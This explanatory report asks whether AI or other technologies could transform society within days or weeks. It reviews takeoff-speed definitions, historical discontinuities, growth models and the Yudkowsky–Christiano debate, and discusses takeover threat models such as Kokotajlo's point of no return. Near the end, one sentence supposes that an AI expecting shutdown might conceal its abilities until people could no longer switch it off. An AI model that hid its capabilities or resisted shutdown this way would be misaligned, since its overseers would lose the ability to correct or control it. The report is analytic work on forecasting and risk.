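# Could biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI transform society overnight?

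## What an overnight transformation would mean

An overnight transformation is a change in most people's work, health, safety or political order that takes days to weeks. Writers on the future of technology have proposed three possible causes. Biotechnology could produce organisms that multiply on their own. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to manufacture things by placing molecules in exact positions under machine control, could in principle build machines that build more machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the research that improves AI. The history of technology is evidence against all three, because inventions often take years to reach factories and decades to reach most households.

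The speed of a change determines how long people have to notice it, test it, regulate it and correct their mistakes. A government that needs eighteen months to pass a law can do so in response to a change that takes ten years, but if the change takes three weeks, it can use only the powers it already has. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, worries mainly about this problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI speeds up progress in general, the paper argues, hard decisions will arrive far faster than human institutions can handle them, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

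Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared fast and slow takeoffs, where a takeoff is the period in which a technology goes from modest to transformative effects. In a slow takeoff, safety researchers would know what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public alarm might also increase the amount of that work, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. These figures are guesses, and the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend pushing the world towards a slow takeoff but aiming today's safety research at a fast one, because in a fast takeoff hardly anyone else will have time to do any.

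*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges a slow takeoff more likely to end well but not clearly safer. AI that was capable but not yet superhuman would upend the economy, and probably society, before the worst dangers arrived, so people would have to face those dangers in an already unfamiliar world.

### Measuring the speed of change

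In the rest of this report, *overnight* means days to weeks, *fast* means months to two years, *rapid* means two years to a decade, and *gradual* means decades.

Other writers use some of the same words differently. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI's "takeoff" from human-level ability to ability vastly beyond it by how long it would take. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used two categories, counting days, weeks and months as fast and years and decades as slow.

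| Speed | Time the change takes | Bostrom's word | Cotton-Barratt and Ord's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Days to weeks | Fast, if only days | Fast |
| Fast | Months to two years | Moderate | Fast for months, slow for years |
| Rapid | Up to a decade | Moderate | Slow |
| Gradual | Decades | Slow | Slow |

The labels writers use matter less than what they are timing. Bostrom times the growth of a machine's ability. A system in one data centre could in theory go from human-level ability to far beyond it in an afternoon without affecting anyone outside the building that day. An overnight transformation of society requires the effects to reach most people.

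In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth, which avoids having to define intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At the recent rate of about 3 per cent a year, world output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is far outside modern experience.

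Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether the world economy has ever failed this test, using estimates of output since prehistory. He did the work for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. He looked for any doubling that took *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two apparent cases, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling in twenty-four thousand. Estimates for the Stone Age are sparse, and Kokotajlo called the older case less clear. But if the later figures are roughly right, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in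 five thousand years.

### Smooth and still fast

A continuous trend has no jumps, but it can still be steep. Throughout the debate, many people confuse "continuous" with "gradual".

Suppose AI can do everything that human workers do, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output grows 3 per cent a year and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from about equal to human output to about three times as much. Total output slightly more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet over those five years, AI's share of the economy rises from about 1 per cent to about three quarters.

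If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only a third of human output. Total output grows by about 50 per cent in the four years before that. This takeoff is fast by the same test, though neither growth curve contains a jump.

The model is biased towards a fast transformation because it treats AI and people as perfect substitutes. If each needs the other, weaker AI systems raise output earlier and the final rise is less abrupt. Even so, a correct prediction that progress will be smooth implies very little about how long it will take.

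### Discovery, scale-up and adoption

"Sudden" also conflates the speed of discovery, scale-up and adoption. Discovery time runs from an open problem to the first working example. Scale-up time runs from that example to a supply large and cheap enough to matter. Adoption time runs until people, firms and institutions use the technology.

Suppose a laboratory finds a compound that halts dementia. Newspapers may fairly call the discovery sudden, but it has not yet helped any patient. Doctors still have to learn whether the compound is safe, a manufacturer has to make it by the tonne, and health services have to pay for it and find the people who need it. We can't infer how long these steps will take from the speed of the discovery.

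The stages between invention and widespread use can overlap, since a manufacturer may risk building the plant before the trials end. Their lengths also vary widely between technologies. Copying a finished program takes almost no time if there are enough computers to run it, whereas a new kind of robot needs factories. A virus or a computer worm needs no adoption, because it spreads without anyone choosing to use it. An overnight transformation therefore needs every stage to be very short or absent.

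### Why output can mislead

World output is attractive as a yardstick because statisticians already measure it. It mostly registers the end of the adoption clock, though, when new tools are in use across much of the economy. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that this may be too late to matter. (GDP is gross domestic product, the usual measure of a country's output.)

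Kokotajlo's argument starts from what he calls the point of no return, the time at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of new AI capabilities, but they may depend on different capabilities, and each comes after its own delay, so anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why. He suspects that the point of no return will come first. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and beating established firms that have already paid for theirs. Seizing political or military power may need much less. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace clerks and drivers, but it could still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted an outstanding strategist.

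Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already fairly clear whose influence would prevail, although world output did not take off until around 1850. A commenter on the essay objected that growth in 1700, at about 0.14 per cent a year, was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 because growth first began to look unusual then, and that the decisive events came earlier.

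The example supports Kokotajlo on the order of events. It gives less support to the claim of suddenness, because European expansion took centuries, though single episodes were much faster. Cortés, for instance, conquered Mexico in about two years. Kokotajlo also concedes that his case is not conclusive and that a point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. He would replace output as the measure with a set of conditions, including whether small failures give warning of large ones, how alarmed people are, and how widely AI progress is spread among competing projects. These conditions are closer than output to what people care about, but they are much harder to measure.

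So economic output remains a fair measure of change in most people's work, since that work could hardly be transformed without affecting production. But it is a poor way to detect changes in safety or political order.

### Doublings

Most arguments for sudden change rest on repeated doubling. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand (exactly 1,024), twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. The time a given increase takes is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, which is how long one doubling takes.

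A thousandfold increase requires about ten doublings. It therefore takes ten days (overnight) if the doubling time is one day, ten months (fast) if it is one month, and ten years (rapid) if it is one year. At the pace of today's world economy, it would take more than two centuries (gradual). A claim that a technology will grow a thousandfold overnight implies a doubling time of roughly two days or less, which others can check.

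Doubling also explains how a steady process can catch people unprepared. Something might need to double thirty times before it matters to the world. After twenty doublings, two thirds of the time has passed, but it has reached only about a thousandth of its final size and most people would not have noticed it.

Whether doubling continues is a different matter. Bostrom's own model of takeoff, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is an equation:

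rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, then its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows at a constant rate. The disagreement is over how fast recalcitrance grows, which the equation alone can't settle.

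### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. Computer engineers have a formula for it, known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and it applies to any process made of steps that follow one another:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that is accelerated, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If the whole process originally took one unit of time, the untouched steps still take 1 − *p*, and the accelerated steps now take *p*/*s* instead of *p*. The overall speedup is the old total divided by the new one, or 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

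If half of a ten-year project is laboratory work, and AI makes that work 100 times faster, the laboratory work shrinks from five years to about eighteen days. The project still takes just over five years, because the other half takes as long as before. Its overall speed less than doubles, increasing by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98.

Accelerating a larger share of the process increases the overall speed-up considerably. With 90 per cent of the time accelerated a hundredfold, the overall speed-up is about 9; with 99 per cent, it is about 50. Raising *s* further soon makes little difference, because even if the accelerated steps took no time, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − *p*). For a ten-year process to finish in two weeks, the steps that nobody can accelerate must originally have taken less than two weeks, or about 0.4 per cent of the total, however advanced the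 technology becomes.

By the same arithmetic, output figures also barely distinguish a large improvement from a far larger one. Statisticians compare output over time by pricing a basket of goods. If half of the spending goes on goods that fall to a tenth of their price, the basket costs 55 per cent of what it did before. If those goods fall to a ten-thousandth of their price, it costs about 50 per cent. The rest of the basket, whose price has not changed, makes up most of the cost in both cases.

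The formula is limited because it takes the list of steps as given. People can drop a step, run two at the same time, or find a route that avoids the slow one, and a much more capable technology might open routes that nobody has considered. A low value of *p* today is therefore weak evidence about *p* after a breakthrough. Some steps are still hard to shorten or avoid. A study of whether a treatment still works after two years takes two years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result and show that it is reliable.

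## How often technologies have jumped far ahead of their trend

Knowing how often sudden progress has happened before makes it easier to judge a prediction of it. AI Impacts, the group for which Kokotajlo checked the history of world output, spent about five years looking for discontinuities, which it defined as jumps in a measured technological trend. It sized each jump by the number of years of progress at the earlier pace that it equaled. In a 100-year jump, a new machine or material achieved at once what would have taken another century at the old pace.

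*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends (38 by the count in the project's tables). Ten events were clearly more than 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and five more were clearly 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 seemed to be at least ten years ahead, but Grace did not count them as clear departures because the earlier data were too patchy or erratic.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

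The researchers started with about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked people on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered rewards. The rewards were $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The researchers then had to choose what to measure. Improvement in the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, could be measured by the amount cleaned per worker per day, the cost, or the number of injured workers. The choice often depended on which figures they could find. They never finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions.

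For each new data point they calculated:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

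The formula gives enormous answers when earlier progress was very slow. On his second voyage, in 1493, Columbus crossed the Atlantic at an average of 5.8 knots (about 6.7 miles an hour). In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), this is a jump of 1,465 years, though he had much the same kind of ships as the year before. A researcher therefore judged, case by case, whether each jump was a clear break from a well-established trend. Ten jumps of more than a century met this test.

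| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
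| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

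Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

### Thresholds

Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic faster. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way for people to cross, and liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in around 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

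Aircraft had become fast gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet. Engineers improved both speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, so when aircraft could finally fly far enough, the record jumped to reflect all the gains in speed since 1903.

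Ballistic missiles had to produce an even sharper break, because they are unpowered for most of their flight and their range depends on their speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile fired at 45 degrees travels:

range = (launch speed)² / *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, a missile must launch at about 5 kilometres a second. Its speed over the ground is about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. In 1945 a Lockheed Constellation aircraft crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots.

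The Soviet R-7 missile, which first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, probably travelled at around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that a missile would have been less than a century ahead of the earlier trend only if it flew slower than 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

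Even a very large jump of this kind can be predictable. Anyone who plotted rocket speeds before 1957 could have seen them rising faster than aircraft speeds and worked out how fast a rocket would travel once it could reach another continent. The jump appears only in the combined record of aircraft and rockets, which leaves out rockets until they can travel between continents.

### New physics

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about 0.5 on this scale to about 2. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated about 4,500, even counting the weight of its casing.

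Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses less rounded figures and gets about 7,000 years. Leaving out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

The nuclear bomb was thousands of times stronger than TNT mainly because splitting an atomic nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging the bonds between atoms. A nuclear bomb also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, which may help explain why no weak nuclear bombs came first. People often cite this threshold as the cause of the jump, but it doesn't explain the jump's size.

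Timing mattered too. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised one was feasible. No government had spent small sums on poor fission weapons before then. The United States was rich and at war, and it was willing to pay about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) for the bomb.

Early atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison favors TNT because its price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon, but there is still no sign of a thousandfold improvement in cost.

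AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. This is plausible for cost, but air forces also cared a great deal about how much a bomb weighed.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, also improved abruptly after a discovery in basic physics. The first, found in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, or about 269 degrees below zero Celsius. A theory published in 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic superconductor that worked at around that limit, and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin. The highest temperature at which a superconductor worked rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year after the discovery, compared with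 0.41 before.

Grace noticed that fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, but doesn't guarantee it. The Egyptians followed Djoser's pyramid with four successively taller ones in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

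### Unusual spending

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East. At its launch in 1858, the ship had about six times the volume of any other afloat. Wooden warships were already close to the limits of their material. Iron hulls allowed ships to be this large, though building one that size still wasn't sensible. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901.

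The Paris Gun was a similar case. The German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, mainly to frighten Parisians. Its shells rose about 25 miles, but they were small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gunners couldn't aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. In cases like these, a record may jump because someone decides to pay for something unusual, without any sudden advance in engineering knowledge.

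### Records and social change

The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Its owners expected its first American voyage to bring in $700,000, but it brought in $120,000. They never filled its holds, and in 1864 they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables.

New York held a parade for the 1858 transatlantic cable, which worked for about a month. One 98-word message took 16 hours to send, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The public then lost confidence in the scheme, and the *Great Eastern* laid the next working cable eight years later. The 1858 cable represented two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but the advance had little practical effect until a cable could stay in service.

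The 1919 flight led to a social change in how most people crossed the Atlantic, but only about thirty years later. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the Atlantic from a landplane service that began in 1945 with 12 passengers. In 1950, 312,000 people crossed by air. Shipping companies began abandoning their liner services only in the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*.

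Important inventions can also fail to produce a jump. AI Impacts studied penicillin's effect on syphilis, one of the main diseases it was used to treat. It found no jump of even ten years in American cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had an effective drug, and the limited evidence AI Impacts reviewed suggests that penicillin was not much better at curing patients who took it. But penicillin was far less unpleasant, so more patients were likely to accept treatment.

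The printing press is a similar case. It was one of the most important inventions in history, but someone looking only for jumps could have missed it. After the press arrived, book production in western Europe ran ahead of its trend, but not by much more than it had in nearby centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, with production doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

### How far to trust the count

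The researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so the results overstate how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound. The trends averaged about one clear jump of more than a century per thousand years, or around a 1 per cent chance per decade. But this average includes long stretches of ancient history with few data, and most of the jumps the researchers found came after 1800, so the chance per decade in a modern trend could be higher.

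Gaps in the data can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, probably because nobody recorded the steps that led to them. Grace expects further work to change many details, though she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

How far a technology jumped ahead of its trend also depends on what is measured. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere compared ships by length and estimated that the *Great Eastern* was only about 40 years ahead of the trend. It was not quite twice as long as earlier ships, but doubling a ship's length, width and depth gives it eight times the volume.

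A more basic problem is deciding what the old trend was. AI Impacts normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential, but the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships fits a hyperbolic curve better. On such a curve, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, and the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. With this curve as the baseline, all eleven jumps AI Impacts measured in the Navy's tonnage disappear, and the *Great Eastern*'s lead falls from 416 years to 11.

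The curve implied ships of unlimited size by 1869, though, so no ship in 1858 could have been more than eleven years ahead of it. That makes the curve a poor guide to what shipbuilders should have expected, and a ship that nobody surpassed in length for 41 years was surely exceptional. The general worry is still reasonable, because an exponential baseline will sometimes show a jump where progress was accelerating all along. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that, over long enough periods, all the relevant measures of computer performance seem to have improved faster than exponentially.

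### Hanson's growth eras

A technology can be centuries ahead of its trend without affecting the growth of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), argues that only a few changes in human history have affected that growth. It divides the past two million years into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate.

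In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates the economy's doubling time at about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Fire, writing and computers each arrived during one of these eras and changed its growth rate little.

These changes were abrupt only by comparison with what came before. The shift to farming took a few millennia and the shift to industry a few centuries, both longer than a human life. But each took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson projects that if growth sped up by a similar factor again, the world economy would double every week to every month. If the shift were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable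 change, and within two more years it might grow a millionfold. Hanson thinks only something able to replace human labour could cause this, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries.

His model also offers a reason why some shifts are sharper than others. It combines the old and new parts of the economy with this formula:

total output = (old^*a* + new^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two parts add up. When *a* is large, the total follows whichever part is bigger, and growth changes quickly once the new part overtakes the old. When *a* is close to zero, each part depends on the other and the change is slow. In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which needed farms to become productive enough to release workers.

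Two shifts are very little evidence for a pattern, and Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. When he fitted his preferred model to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold.

There may also have been no separate eras at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger:

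growth rate = *s* × (world output)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. He writes that, plotted this way, the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". The choice of baseline has the same effect here as it had for the Navy's ships.

Roodman's curve also reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. He doesn't take this literally, since it is physically impossible, but he thinks it is a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity has instead grown by equal yearly additions, whose size has occasionally changed. These models imply very different futures from the same past, in which world output has never doubled in much less than fifteen years.

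## Whether AI could speed up its own improvement within months

Roodman's curve steepens because a larger economy can pay for more of the investment and research that make it grow. This feedback loop takes years because it runs through the whole economy. AI research could form a much shorter loop. AI systems already help write the code for their successors and run experiments to improve them. If those successors are better researchers, they will speed up the work again.

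An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than any person at such activities could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good was too confident. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even with AI doing all the research, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. Many people call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, lists uses of the phrase that range from any feedback at all to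 fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers from outside.

### The condition for acceleration

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it reads:

yearly improvement in efficiency = *δ* × (research input)^*λ* × (efficiency)^(1 − *β*)

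Software efficiency doubles when the same result takes half as much computing. *δ* is a constant. *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. *β* is above zero because people tend to find the easy ideas first. *β* plays much the same role as recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research input and then holds it steady. Efficiency grows faster at first, but its growth slowly falls as ideas get harder to find. Growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has doubled *λ*/*β* times. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research input produces.

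A laboratory of human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain its pace, but AI systems that do research can increase their own numbers by improving the software they run on. When that software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Each round of progress then leads to a larger one if doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubles efficiency again, and to a smaller one if it less than doubles it.

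The table shows one case below this threshold, one at it and one above it. In all three, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, slightly faster than the recent pace.

| Return to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (*λ* = 0.75, *β* = 0.5) | 6 months | 3 months | 38 days | 2.6 years |
| 1 (*λ* = *β*) | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
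| 0.67 (*λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.75) | 6 months | 1 year | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |

In the accelerating case, the first thousandfold gain takes 31 months and the second takes less than six. The equation gives infinite efficiency about 38 months after the start, though some limit would intervene before then. For most of that time, the loop improves at a speed that looks fairly ordinary, even though it is above the threshold from the first day.

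Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by comparing how fast efficiency and research inputs have grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1, on the threshold. This estimate is very rough. Other studies they cite put efficiency growth at between 1.5-fold a year for small models and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If inputs triple each year, the return could be from about 0.4 to 2.1.

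The model also leaves out gains in intelligence, since it represents progress as more copies of a researcher whose ability stays the same. A laboratory that could make its AI researchers more intelligent as well might progress faster than the equation predicts.

### Computing power and slow experiments

The calculation so far assumes that more researchers means proportionally more research. But AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the supply of computers may not grow with the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the number of computers available for experiments does not, many researchers will have to wait to test their ideas.

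The size of the effect depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists often assume that a firm spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Another estimate in the paper puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. Under that assumption and estimate, doubling only the number of researchers multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 per cent. Progress would then accelerate only if the return to research exceeded 3, instead of 1.

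That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Very good researchers might learn more from each experiment, or choose experiments that need far less computing. But some experiments may have no substitute, in which case adding researchers would eventually achieve almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and computing can replace each other at AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

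Better algorithms may also need bigger computers before they are much use. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency had grown by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing) × computing

If algorithm quality and computing both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing, because computing is still 10. If computing then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In this model, even brilliant discoveries by an AI researcher could add nothing to capability until someone built more data centres.

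A less discouraging explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found is that AI companies have expected their computing power to keep growing, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If that growth stopped, they might look for different methods and find them.

AI will probably also help with some parts of the work much more than others, and the parts it helps least will then limit overall progress. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half their maximum speed, even perfect code can only double the current speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

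The time each round of AI self-improvement takes also matters. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this the generation time and argues that most models neglect it. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, so it can't do so if building and testing each new system takes at least a month, however large the improvements are.

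A minimum generation time still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose each generation takes a month, and successive generations improve the software 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and so on. After six months, the software would be about two million times better. The minimum matters far more for a claim about days or weeks, because there is time for only one or two generations.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

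Long before figures like these existed, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would improve itself abruptly. He debated this with Hanson in 2008 and later with Christiano. Scott Alexander summarises both debates in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky thought the change could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, as measured by his own test of world output, but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, so they disagreed less than their arguments suggest.

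Christiano argues that useful inventions have slightly less useful predecessors. Before anyone builds an AI that is brilliant at AI research, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will speed up research and earn money, so the world will already be changing when the brilliant one arrives.

Yudkowsky thinks there may be a threshold above which intelligence has much larger effects. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase had no dramatic result, but the second led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. AI companies might likewise make modest gains by enlarging their models several times, then transform society by enlarging them once more.

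The comparison also suggests a timescale, though Alexander considers it very forced. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year.

Christiano's best reply is that chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or technology, so evolution could leave large, easy improvements unused for millions of years. AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they would quickly find any easy gains. Yudkowsky conceded that this should change the shape of the curve. But he pointed out that brains selected for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants, with no practice along the way. He saw no reason to expect an almost-general AI to come first and have a tenth of a general AI's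 practical effect. Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight, and Christiano's argument does seem stronger.

Both also appealed to the history of technology. Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and Christiano cited ships, computers and chess programs. AI Impacts' record supports Yudkowsky on the bomb. The aeroplane is a weaker example, because people had been flying for sixteen years before anyone crossed the Atlantic non-stop. There are enough precedents that either side can find some to support its view.

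Yudkowsky's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is that progress could be smooth on some measure and still surprise nearly everyone. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Regulation could also hide the early stages, since a government can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after they work, but an AI able to cause a catastrophe would not need a licence to do so. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also conceal its abilities until they no longer could. In all these cases, the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects as a warning might never appear in the economic figures.

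Yudkowsky also objected to extrapolating past rates of progress, because people working at human speed produced them. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours could fit the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing into about 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need eighteen months to develop the next generation of computer hardware. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds, but as Alexander says, other inputs would limit progress long before it got that fast. Someone would still have to make the chips. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the old rate would continue, but we can't use it to estimate the new rate.

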